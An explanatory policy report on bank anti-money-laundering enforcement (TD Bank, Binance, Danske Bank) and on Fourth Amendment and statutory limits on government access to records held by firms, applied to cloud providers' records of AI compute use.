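Private record-keeping works only if firms keep the records and file the reports that the law requires. TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank neglected these duties for years, and each agreed to pay more than $2 billion. TD kept records of its customers' payments but never checked most of them for signs of crime. Binance often didn't know who its customers were, and Danske misled American banks about customers of its Estonian branch.

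### TD Bank

The monitoring software at TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, skipped most checks and all domestic electronic transfers of the kind used for wages and bills. According to the Justice Department, it missed 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, but three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees.

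TD Bank knew for years that it was not monitoring domestic transfers. Staff proposed doing so in 2012, but a senior manager rejected the idea, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). An internal assessment in 2017 stated that no such monitoring existed. Later assessments wrongly stated that it did, because nobody had tested which transactions the software covered. Cost was a large part of the reason the bank did not fix the problem. The heads of compliance listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments, and in 2021 managers called new monitoring rules "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

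Some of the reports TD did file were misleading. A network run by Da Ying Sze put more than $400 million through the bank, much of it drug money in cash. Branch employees knew Sze, who handed out gift cards, but they left his name off more than 500 currency transaction reports (CTRs), so investigators spent time on the wrong person. When branch staff raised concerns about the network internally, a manager told them they didn't need to raise them again for six months because the bank was already investigating.

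Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on how much the old software missed, but they didn't tell regulators. TD started to address the gap only after a regulator learned of it. The bank then said it had long rated these transfers as low risk, but it could find no document to support this.

In October 2024, TD became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the Justice Department. The criminal case cost TD $1.43 billion in penalties and $452 million in forfeiture (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty, and two bank regulators imposed $573.5 million between them. These figures add up to almost $3.8 billion, but TD paid about $3 billion because the agencies gave it credit for some of what it paid the others. FinCEN collected $757 million of its $1.3 billion penalty.

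TD also accepted five years of probation and two outside monitors, and its main regulator restricted its growth. According to FinCEN, it must pay a consultant to review its old transactions and file the reports it missed. Ni (2026) reported in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* that two former employees received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts. Fixing the problems in its US business was still a priority in December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). But the US business has recovered well. In *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, Place (2026) described rapidly growing profits and plans for 100 new branches.

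### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, served more than a million US customers on its main platform without registering with FinCEN. It filed no suspicious activity reports from its launch in July 2017 until July 2023, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023). Its chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to report anything.

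Until August 2021, anyone could open a Binance account with just an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. Criminals kept transactions at or just under this limit, much as they keep cash transactions under the $10,000 reporting threshold. BestMixer, a service that disguised the origin of cryptocurrency, moved more than $40 million by splitting it across accounts, mostly in transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin.

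Binance also falsified some of the records it kept. Staff privately asked valuable American customers for new documents that would make them look foreign. In late 2020, a senior manager had an employee change the country code for US users in an internal database from "U.S." to "UNKWN".

Investigators had trouble getting access on demand as well. For years, Binance resisted subpoenas from US agents unless the agents first agreed to protect it against any resulting legal costs. It also had a procedure for hinting to its most valuable customers that they were under investigation, although it cooperated with police in many other cases.

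FinCEN started its investigation of Binance on its own initiative, without a tip from an examiner, the police or the company. It had an unusual advantage because cryptocurrency transfers appear on blockchains, most of which are public ledgers. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported, including more than $250 million in direct dealings with Hydra, a Russian online drug market.

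Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion to four agencies. FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty but credited $2.47 billion paid to other agencies and suspended $150 million, leaving $780 million to collect. It also required a monitor for five years. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and received a four-month prison sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, but the pardon did not cancel the company's obligations.

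Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor in September 2026, when prosecutors began investigating possible breaches of sanctions on Iran, according to Daodu's *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (2026). FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement. Neither the company nor its staff had been charged in the sanctions investigation, which could end without any case being brought.

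### Danske Bank

In 2007 Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a Finnish bank with a branch in Estonia. Thousands of the branch's customers lived outside Estonia, many in Russia and other former Soviet countries. The branch kept its records on a separate computer system, and Danske dropped a plan to move them to its own system because of the cost. In 2018 an investigation that Danske commissioned found that about €200 billion had passed through the accounts of these and similar customers between 2007 and 2015.

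The branch needed accounts at American banks to move dollars. Those banks also have monitoring duties, but they could see only the payments and had to ask Danske who was behind them. In its plea agreement, Danske admitted that it had misled the American banks about its customers and its controls. The branch moved about $160 billion through them.

The most important warning came in December 2013 from Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit. He told executives in Copenhagen that the branch was dealing with criminals. He had noticed that a British company moving large sums through the branch had told the UK company register it was dormant. Danske's auditors confirmed serious problems within weeks, but the bank did not tell the American banks the truth and did not finish closing the accounts until about the start of 2016. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* began to expose the scandal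 in 2017, and Estonia's regulator ordered the branch to close in 2019.

Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. The charge was for lying to other banks, not for failing to file reports. Danske paid about $2.1 billion in total to American and Danish authorities, and the US court put it on probation for three years.

### How long detection took

| | TD Bank | Binance | Danske Bank |
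|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 2012 or earlier | July 2017 | 2007 |
| Penalty | October 2024 | November 2023 | December 2022 |
| Delay | At least 12 years | Just over 6 years | About 15 years |
| Amount | About $3 billion | About $4.3 billion | About $2.1 billion |
| Compared with earnings | About 1.3 times the US bank's 2023 profit | No published accounts | About nine times its gross income from the customers concerned |

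The delays include the time investigators and lawyers needed to build and settle each case. Nine of the 15 years in Danske's case came after Wilkinson's warning. The delays in these cases are probably longer than usual, because a failure that a supervisor catches in its first year rarely grows into a multibillion-dollar case.

Supervisors could have caught all three failures earlier. An examiner who read TD's 2017 assessment would have learned that the bank wasn't monitoring domestic transfers. The later assessments were wrong, but an examiner could have run a few suspicious test payments through the software to see whether it flagged them. Estonia's regulator criticized Danske's Estonian branch in 2007, and Russia's central bank warned the Danish regulator about it the same year. FinCEN could have noticed that Binance, the largest exchange in the world, had never sent it a report.

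Employees knew about the problems long before the government did. FinCEN now has a whistleblower program, which it says evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. The program does not yet take applications for awards because the rule that would allow them is not final.

### Would a central database have caught them?

FinCEN already had some of the evidence against TD in its database. One customer, supposedly a travel agency in Pennsylvania, generated nearly 2,000 CTRs covering more than $85 million in cash. TD never filed a SAR on this cash activity, and FinCEN's account of the case mentions no one in government who spotted the pattern. Sze's network also generated CTRs. In 2020, one company in the network, supposedly a clothing business, was handling $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter while the pandemic was closing shops. The CTRs often misidentified the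 person conducting the transaction, but they still recorded the cash.

Binance is an even better test, because anyone could already look up many of its customers' transfers on a blockchain. The government therefore had something close to a central feed of those transfers, yet it still took six years to penalize the company. The comparison is imperfect because blockchains don't show customers' names or trades within an exchange, though a feed of Binance's records would also have lacked the names, which Binance had failed to collect.

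If the government had received records of all TD's payments, it would also have needed people to examine them. The bank estimated that it would have to almost triple its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new software. The government would have needed a similar number of people, or it would have left trillions of dollars' worth of transactions unexamined.

Much smaller reports might have worked better. If TD had told its regulator each year what share of its payments the software covered, and someone had checked the figure, the gap would have been obvious. Totals can also show a regulator suspicious patterns without giving it customers' names. TD had no branches in Latin America, yet its customers withdrew more than $750 million from cash machines in five countries there and in the Caribbean. They withdrew nearly half of that in Colombia, far more than in Mexico, whose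 economy is about four times as large.

Discovering suspicious payments late does less damage if the firm kept records. TD's consultant can still find suspicious payments from years ago because the bank kept the details. Binance agreed to a similar review, but the firm can't recover the name of a customer who gave only an email address and has since disappeared. Fining a firm for failing to record information doesn't give investigators that information.

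### Do the fines deter other firms?

These cases show that governments can enforce the duty to keep records and report, even against a foreign company that had avoided registering. Enforcement also changes how firms operate. TD, for example, nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while it was under investigation.

It is less clear whether the fines deter firms that regulators haven't caught. FinCEN penalized TD in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme, but the bank neglected its monitoring for another decade. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN issued only three penalties, to TD, a cash transport company and a casino, though hundreds of thousands of firms and other filers send it reports. Bank regulators also impose penalties, so the overall risk of being penalized is higher than FinCEN's count suggests.

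Delay also weakens deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank saves $200 million a year by skimping on compliance, expects a $3 billion fine if caught, and discounts future money at 5% a year. If regulators would catch it after three years, the savings are worth about $545 million today and the fine about $2.6 billion, so skimping pays only if the chance of getting caught is below about 21%. If regulators would take 12 years, the savings are worth about $1.77 billion and the fine only $1.67 billion, so skimping pays even if the bank is certain to get caught. Real banks also face growth limits and repair costs, which make neglect less attractive, but the managers who cut the budget may have left by the time the fine arrives.

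One remedy is a penalty that grows with the delay. In the TD case, prosecutors used a rarely used provision that allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks an adequate program, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024). The maximum fine is about $183 million a year, nearly as much as the bank in the example saves.

In October 2026, two years after TD's plea, the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failures that included not reporting Chinese money laundering networks. *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) reported that the bank, the country's second-largest, admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. Earlier fines had evidently not made every large bank comply, though some of the violations may predate those fines. The new fine put compliance officers at other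 banks on alert about weak oversight of their monitoring software, according to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*.

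## When the government needs a warrant for records a firm holds

Fines for missing bank reports depend on the government's power to make a bank record its customers' transactions and to read many of those records without a warrant. The US Supreme Court accepted both powers in the 1970s. It has since required warrants for some other records that firms hold, most recently in June 2026. Whether the government needs a warrant for a new kind of record, such as a log of computing use, therefore depends on which of these kinds it resembles.

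The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence and the warrant describes what police may search. A subpoena, which orders someone to produce documents, is much easier to get. No judge has to approve it first, though the recipient can ask a court to cancel it.

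Since 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else, so officials can get it from that person or firm without a warrant.

### Bank records and dialed numbers

In 1972 a California bank, several bank customers and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop the Treasury from enforcing the Bank Secrecy Act. They argued that a bank copying checks on government orders was acting as a government agent and seizing its customers' records. The Supreme Court disagreed in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It held that keeping the records was not a search, because officials still needed a subpoena or some other existing legal process to see them. It also noted that the bank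 had taken part in the transactions and that many banks had kept such records before the Act. The Court gave little attention to the banks' complaint about the cost of keeping the records.

Reports are harder to justify than retention, because the information leaves the bank before anyone has asked about a particular customer. A lower court had struck down the rules on domestic reports because the Act let the Treasury demand details of almost any transaction. The Supreme Court considered only the Treasury's actual demand, a report of each cash transaction above $10,000. It upheld this duty against the banks' objections because the transactions were abnormally large and the information required was limited and relevant. It didn't decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued claimed to have made a cash transaction that large.

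In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right to object to subpoenas for his bank records. In January 1973, firefighters had found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a burning Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Treasury agents then took subpoenas to two banks for nearly four months of his records, and the banks gave them copies of his checks and other documents without telling him. The Court reasoned that these were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed, and that he had taken the risk that the banks would pass on what he told them. It reached this conclusion even though the Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep the records.

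In a footnote to *Miller*, the Supreme Court pointed out that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas, not a blanket reporting requirement or a wide-ranging inquiry into "intimate areas" of someone's life. The ruling therefore did not approve every way of collecting bank records.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to phone numbers. A woman who had been robbed in Baltimore was getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police traced a car in her neighborhood to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant or court order, they had the phone company record the numbers dialed from his home, and he called her that same day. The Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search. It reasoned that callers know they must give numbers to the phone company and see their long-distance calls listed on their bills. Smith objected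 that phone companies did not usually record local calls like his. The Court replied that constitutional protection should not depend on a company's billing practices.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that people who need a phone have no realistic choice about sharing the numbers they dial. He also thought the majority's reasoning would let the government shrink people's rights just by announcing plans to monitor them. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records.

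### A week of locations, then two hours

Marshall's point about choice helped decide *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, without a warrant. The records logged his position an average of 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

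The Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained seven days of phone location records. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because a log of someone's movements reveals far more than checks or dialed numbers do, and because people don't voluntarily share that log in any meaningful sense when a phone is indispensable to modern life. The majority left open whether police would need a warrant for less than a week of data.

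*Chatrie* answered that question. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. This one covered the area within 150 meters of the credit union. Google searched Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It eventually gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

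On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only about two hours of Chatrie's movements. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She found that Location History was even more precise than the records in *Carpenter*, and that it let police look back at the movements of people nobody had suspected at the time. Users also consulted it as a personal journal. She wrote that they could reasonably see it as their own, like the emails, photographs and calendars they stored on Google's servers.

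The government argued that two hours of data reveal little, but Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The government also argued that users had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted them to do so, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something.

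Although the database belonged to Google and not to the police, officials could still pick out whichever hours they wanted from a record of nearly everything a user had done. The majority therefore held that storing records privately does not protect people's privacy enough if officials can get them without a warrant.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the test of reasonable expectations of privacy and ask instead whether the data were Chatrie's property. Chatrie's agreement with Google described the data as his information and let him edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch therefore counted the data among Chatrie's "effects", as he would a diary.

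Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have applied *Miller* because Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to a company that used it for its own business. He also asked why location data should get more protection than bank records, which can show that someone paid an abortion clinic or donated to a religious group. Kagan's opinion doesn't fully answer this, since bank cards are about as hard to avoid as phones. The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so the Fourth Amendment still doesn't require police to get a warrant for bank records. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

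The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from his victory, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts can admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

### How Google narrowed the search

Under the warrant, Google would first give the police anonymous location data for every phone in the area, then more data on phones the police selected, and finally the names of a smaller group. The warrant contained very little guidance on how the police should choose.

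After the first step, the police asked for further data and account information on all 19 devices Google had found. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurrence that they cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. She thought the later steps violated the Fourth Amendment because the police could get more sensitive data without going back to a judge.

This is direct evidence that a private record-keeper can restrain a search. A judge had approved the warrant, and nothing in it prevented the police from getting the extra data on all 19 devices. Because the company objected, the police did not get that data for ten of them.

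However, Google's objection did not protect everyone. Data from three of the nine remaining devices showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. One case also does not show how often firms object. The banks in *Miller* gave the agents what they asked for without protest.

Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A firm that keeps records by choice can stop keeping them, and the government then loses access on demand. A government that wants to rely on such records needs a law that requires firms to keep them, as the Bank Secrecy Act does.

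### What a firm can refuse on its own behalf

Miller could not challenge the subpoenas, but his banks could have, because firms have Fourth Amendment rights in their own business records. Those rights matter most when customers have no rights in the same records.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this principle to hotels. Los Angeles made hotels record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to police on demand. An owner who refused could get up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying. Under the ruling, police could use a subpoena they issued themselves instead of a warrant, as long as the owner could contest it first. The hotel owners did not challenge the duty to keep the registers.

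A 2018 New York City law went further and would have made Airbnb and its competitors send the city details of every rental each month, including hosts' names and addresses. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), federal judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He held that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in keeping their customer records private, and that taking all of the records every month, without suspecting anyone in particular, was probably unreasonable. His ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, and the two sides settled in 2020.

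The reporting rule that the Supreme Court upheld in *Shultz* also covered bank customers whom nobody suspected. But it applied only to unusually large cash transactions, while New York wanted every booking.

A rule requiring compute providers to report each training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would resemble the bank reports, while one requiring them to upload every customer's usage logs each month would resemble New York's law. The proposal that cloud companies report each customer's total use twice a year is harder to classify, because it covers every customer but reveals little about each one. Sending the totals to auditors instead of the government would not remove the constitutional problem, since the law would still force companies to hand them over.

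As an exception, officials can sometimes inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant or a chance for prior review. In *Patel*, the Court said that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that running a huge cluster of AI chips does pose such a risk, but it would be risky for a reporting law to depend on winning this argument.

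### Applying the cases to compute records

None of these Supreme Court cases involved compute records, so lawyers have to reason by analogy.

| Record | Closest cases | Does the Fourth Amendment require a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and billing | *Miller* | Almost certainly not |
| Chip-hours used | *Miller* and *Smith* | Probably not |
| Network and power measurements | *Smith* or *Carpenter*, depending on the detail | Unsettled |
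| Stored code, data and model weights | *Chatrie* | Probably |

A compute provider makes identity and billing records to sell its service, and it is a party to every sale, like the banks in *Miller*. *Shultz* suggests that Congress could require providers to keep these records for years.

The answer for chip-hours is nearly as clear. Customers choose how many chips to rent and see the total on their bills, much as phone customers saw their long-distance calls. The total shows how big a job was but not what the customer was making. A customer could argue that a modern business needs cloud computing as much as a person needs a phone. But in *Carpenter* the Court also relied on how much location data reveals about someone's private life, and chip-hours reveal very little.

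Network and power measurements are harder to classify. Providers take them to run their data centers, and many customers may never see them, so it is hard to argue that customers knowingly shared them. The same was true of the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. Yet a cluster's daily power use, or the amount of data it sends, resembles a dialed number because it shows that something happened but not the content.

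More detailed measurements might deserve more protection. If traffic patterns revealed what individual people had asked a chatbot, for example, a court might treat them like location data. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a heat detector at a house, even though the detector was unlikely to reveal anything intimate. But the law gives homes special protection, so that case is much weaker support for protecting a data center.

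Customers have the best claim to the code, data and model weights they store with a provider. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can usually run the model. These files resemble the emails and documents that Kagan described as a user's own. Gorsuch's property test also supports the customers' claim, since they can normally change their files, delete them and keep others out. Even Alito might agree, because his argument that Chatrie had no property interest in the information Google handed over would be hard to apply to a company's own model.

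The Supreme Court limited its holding in *Chatrie* to location data. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, notes that a statute already requires a warrant for stored content. It says the majority opinion suggests that the Constitution does too.

This limits what a record-keeping law could make providers do. In *Miller*, the Court said it would not matter if the banks had acted as government agents, because the customer had no protected interest in the records. But a customer probably has a protected interest in stored code and weights. If a law made providers open customers' files and log what they found, a court could well treat the inspection as a government search. Making providers log chip-hours would not raise this problem.

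Officials might also ask a provider to search all its accounts, for instance to find every customer who used more than 10,000 chips last month. Courts disagree about whether similar requests to find everyone who typed certain words into a search engine require a warrant. A Colorado decision in 2023 required one, and a Pennsylvania decision in 2025 did not (Paul, Weiss, 2026). The request about chips is less intrusive because it doesn't reveal what anyone was reading or thinking about.

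### When the customer is a company

Customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model are mostly companies, which have weaker privacy rights than people. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were about protecting people's private lives, including their families, health, politics and religion. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court quoted its 1950 statement that corporations have "no equality with individuals" in the right to privacy. Officials could check that a company was obeying the law even if their motive was "nothing more than official curiosity". An agency's demand had to be within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry, but the agency did not need probable cause.

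The government can therefore probably get a company's usage records more easily than an individual's. A company's code and weights are still its own papers, and it could object if agents seized them from a provider without a warrant. But an agency with the right legal powers could often subpoena the company itself. The company would then know about the demand and could contest it, whereas Miller learned of the subpoenas to his banks too late to object.

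The same rules would apply to a developer that trains models on its own chips. It has shared nothing with a provider, so the government can't rely on the third-party doctrine. As a company, it must still answer reasonable demands for its records, but it can invoke the right to prior review from *Patel*.

A company's account can also contain other people's private papers. An AI developer may store millions of users' conversations with a chatbot on servers it rents. Those users have at least as strong a claim to privacy as Chatrie had, even if the developer's own claim is weak. Officials who demanded everything in the developer's account could need a warrant because of the conversations, even if they only wanted to know how many chips the developer had used.

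## Subpoenas, national security letters and court orders for stored records

The Constitution probably doesn't require a warrant for records of how many chip-hours a customer used, so other laws largely determine how officials can get them. Officials can use several legal instruments, which differ in who approves the demand and how much evidence it requires.

Congress set rules for government access to records held by online companies in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under section 2703 of the U.S. Code (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*), officials need stronger legal authority to get more revealing information. With a subpoena, they can get basic account details, including a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and the types of service used. For most other records about the customer, they need a court order under section 2703(d) (a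 "(d) order"). For the customer's files and messages, they generally need a warrant.

### Six instruments

The table runs roughly from the weakest outside check to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Standard of proof | What it can get from a cloud company | May the firm tell its customer? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | An agency with power under a statute | Relevant to a lawful inquiry | Basic account details | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Ask a court to cancel it, or refuse and make the agency sue |
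| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, for a grand jury | Relevant to a possible crime | Basic account details | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Ask a court to cancel it |
| National security letter | The FBI | Relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Name, address, length of service and perhaps logs of communications | No, if the FBI certifies that disclosure could do harm | Ask a court to set aside the letter or the secrecy |
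| (d) order | A judge | Specific facts showing reasonable grounds to think the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Any record about the customer except content | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow it |
| Foreign intelligence business-records order | A judge of a secret court | Specific facts suggesting that the records concern a foreign power or its agent | Probably nothing, in investigations begun since March 2020 | No | No set procedure in the current version |
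| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Everything, including stored files | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow it |

As written, the 1986 Act still lets officials get some stored files with a subpoena or a (d) order if they tell the customer first. Microsoft refuses to hand over content without a warrant, relying on an appeals court ruling about email.

Officials don't have to tell the customer when they obtain records other than content. The company may usually tell the customer, but a judge can forbid it, for example if disclosure might lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. With a national security letter, the FBI can impose secrecy without going to a judge first.

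### The business-records power that lapsed in 2020

A secret court oversees surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. In 2001, section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask this court for an order to obtain "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard of proof, as Liu explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). These changes lapsed on March 15, 2020, and the law went back to its 1998 text. The FBI can still use the broader power for investigations or offenses that began before that date.

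For newer investigations, the FBI can obtain records by order only from hotels, physical storage firms, vehicle rental firms, and carriers such as airlines. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) describe a physical storage facility as a business that provides space to store "goods or materials". The FBI can therefore get an order for a storage locker company's records, but probably not for a data center's.

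In a 2021 reply to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice complained of "critical gaps". It argued that a (d) order might not fill them because the FBI may not have enough unclassified information to put before an ordinary court. The lapse also removed the law's explicit ban on requests that don't name a specific search term, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had warned it would.

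Both versions were still in force in April 2026, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Since then, Congress has argued over a different power, section 702 of FISA, which lets the government order companies to hand over the data of particular foreigners abroad. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until March 17, 2027, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Until then, the government may be able to use it to get a foreign customer's data from an American cloud company. The gap the Justice Department described matters most for customers inside the United States.

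### How often officials use them

The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, containing 29,203 requests. In 2024 it issued 10,854 letters containing 37,267 requests, according to the earlier edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*. One person can be the subject of many requests, for instance one for each email account. Figures that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress suggest that the 2025 requests concerned about 7,500 people at most.

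Business-records orders have become rare. The secret court approved 11 in 2022 and three in 2025, all under the older, broader version of the law. Under the three 2025 orders, the government collected an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. The number is so high because it includes the identifiers of everyone in contact with a target. Two of the three orders didn't identify a particular individual, account or device, and could have named something like an address instead. All three changed between the government's first draft and the court's approval, which suggests that the judges did not simply sign them.

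ODNI doesn't count criminal subpoenas, 2703(d) orders or warrants, so companies' own reports are the best guide to those. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* covers 27,412 requests for consumer data that police worldwide made in the second half of 2025. Microsoft rejected 20.6% of them and found no data for another 13%. It disclosed content in about 5% and other records in 61%.

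Requests about business customers are much rarer. Microsoft received 190 in the same six months of late 2025, according to its *Government Requests Report*, and handed over no data in 96 of them (51%). In the first half of 2024, it had handed over nothing in 71% of such cases. The number of cases in which it disclosed data nearly doubled between the two periods, from 48 to 94.

AI and data companies report even fewer requests. Anthropic received no government requests for customer data in the first half of 2025, and the cloud data company Snowflake received five, according to Snowflake's *Law Enforcement Report Request* (2025). There is therefore very little evidence about how a compute provider would respond to a demand for an AI developer's usage records.

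### Getting one customer's chip records

Suppose investigators suspect that a start-up renting chips from a US cloud company is a front for a Chinese firm and is deliberately breaching export controls. They want to know how much computing power the start-up has used in the past six months.

Investigators would probably start by asking the provider to preserve its records. Under section 2703, the provider must then keep what it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. These requests don't need a judge's approval, but they can't recover records the provider has already deleted. If investigators want six months of detailed logs and the provider keeps them for only 30 days, five of those months are already gone.

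The next step depends on whether the provider is a "remote computing service" under the Stored Communications Act. The same chapter of the U.S. Code (2010) defines the term to cover companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A cloud company that rents chips to anyone who can pay fits this definition well. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepts that the Act applies to it. AWS's publication *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* adds that, since 2018, the law has explicitly covered data that such companies store abroad.

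With a subpoena, investigators could learn who pays for the account and what kind of service it uses. Session times might show how long the chips ran, but Congress added the phrase "session times" in 2001, long before anyone rented thousands of chips to train an AI model, and a court might not read it to cover chip use. Even if a court did, investigators could work out only the chips' peak speed and how long they ran. To estimate compute, they would also need the number of chips and their utilization.

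The number of chips matters a great deal. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at a third of that speed for 90 days, eight H100s would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and 8,000 would perform about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

The investigators would need a (d) order to get the full usage logs. The subpoena might supply the specific facts a judge requires for that order, such as evidence that a Chinese company was paying the bills. The investigators would need a warrant to look at the start-up's code or model weights.

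A national security letter would probably add little. ODNI lists "electronic communication transactional records" among the things the FBI can demand this way, but Microsoft says the letters can only be used for basic subscriber information. Either way, a log of chip-hours isn't obviously a record of a communication. The relevant statute applies to communications providers, and a firm that only rents out chips may not be one.

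The rules mostly don't cover routine supervision. A regulator that only wants to check whether a customer has passed a computing threshold isn't investigating a crime, so it can't get a (d) order. It could ask the customer directly, or get the records from the provider with the customer's consent. Otherwise it would probably need a new law.

Some of the largest users of compute fall outside the Act. A developer that trains models on its own chips is not serving the public, and a company that runs a data center for a single developer may not be either. Their records are easier to get because the Act's limits on subpoenas don't apply. A grand jury could subpoena complete chip logs as ordinary business records.

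### How much a firm's involvement protects its customers

When a demand for records goes to a firm, someone outside the government at least reads it. Microsoft rejects demands that are unsigned, too broad or from an agency without authority, and it can also go to court. Lawsuits by Microsoft and other technology companies led the government in 2014 to let them publish figures on FISA orders for the first time.

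But the share of demands that fail is a poor measure of resistance. Microsoft rejects some demands over paperwork errors, which police can correct before trying again. When it redirects police to a business customer, they may get the same data there. In the first half of 2016, Amazon answered only 42% of subpoenas in full and provided no data for 28% (Amazon, 2016). It also provided none for 21% of search warrants, which a judge had already approved. Amazon counted these demands as valid, so many probably failed because it didn't have the data.

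The law gives companies little reason to contest orders for customer records. Customers can't sue a provider for obeying a valid order, while a provider that refuses one risks being held in contempt of court. Section 2703 lets a provider contest a (d) order if it covers an unusually large amount of data or would burden the provider unduly. These grounds protect the company's time more than the customer's privacy. A company can raise other objections, but it has to care enough to pay lawyers to do so.

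When officials want a business customer's data, AWS and Microsoft both say that they try to send them to the customer first, and Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* describes a similar policy. Since 2017, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to request data from the business itself unless there are special circumstances. An AI developer that uses a cloud company would therefore often learn of a demand and could contest it with its own lawyers.

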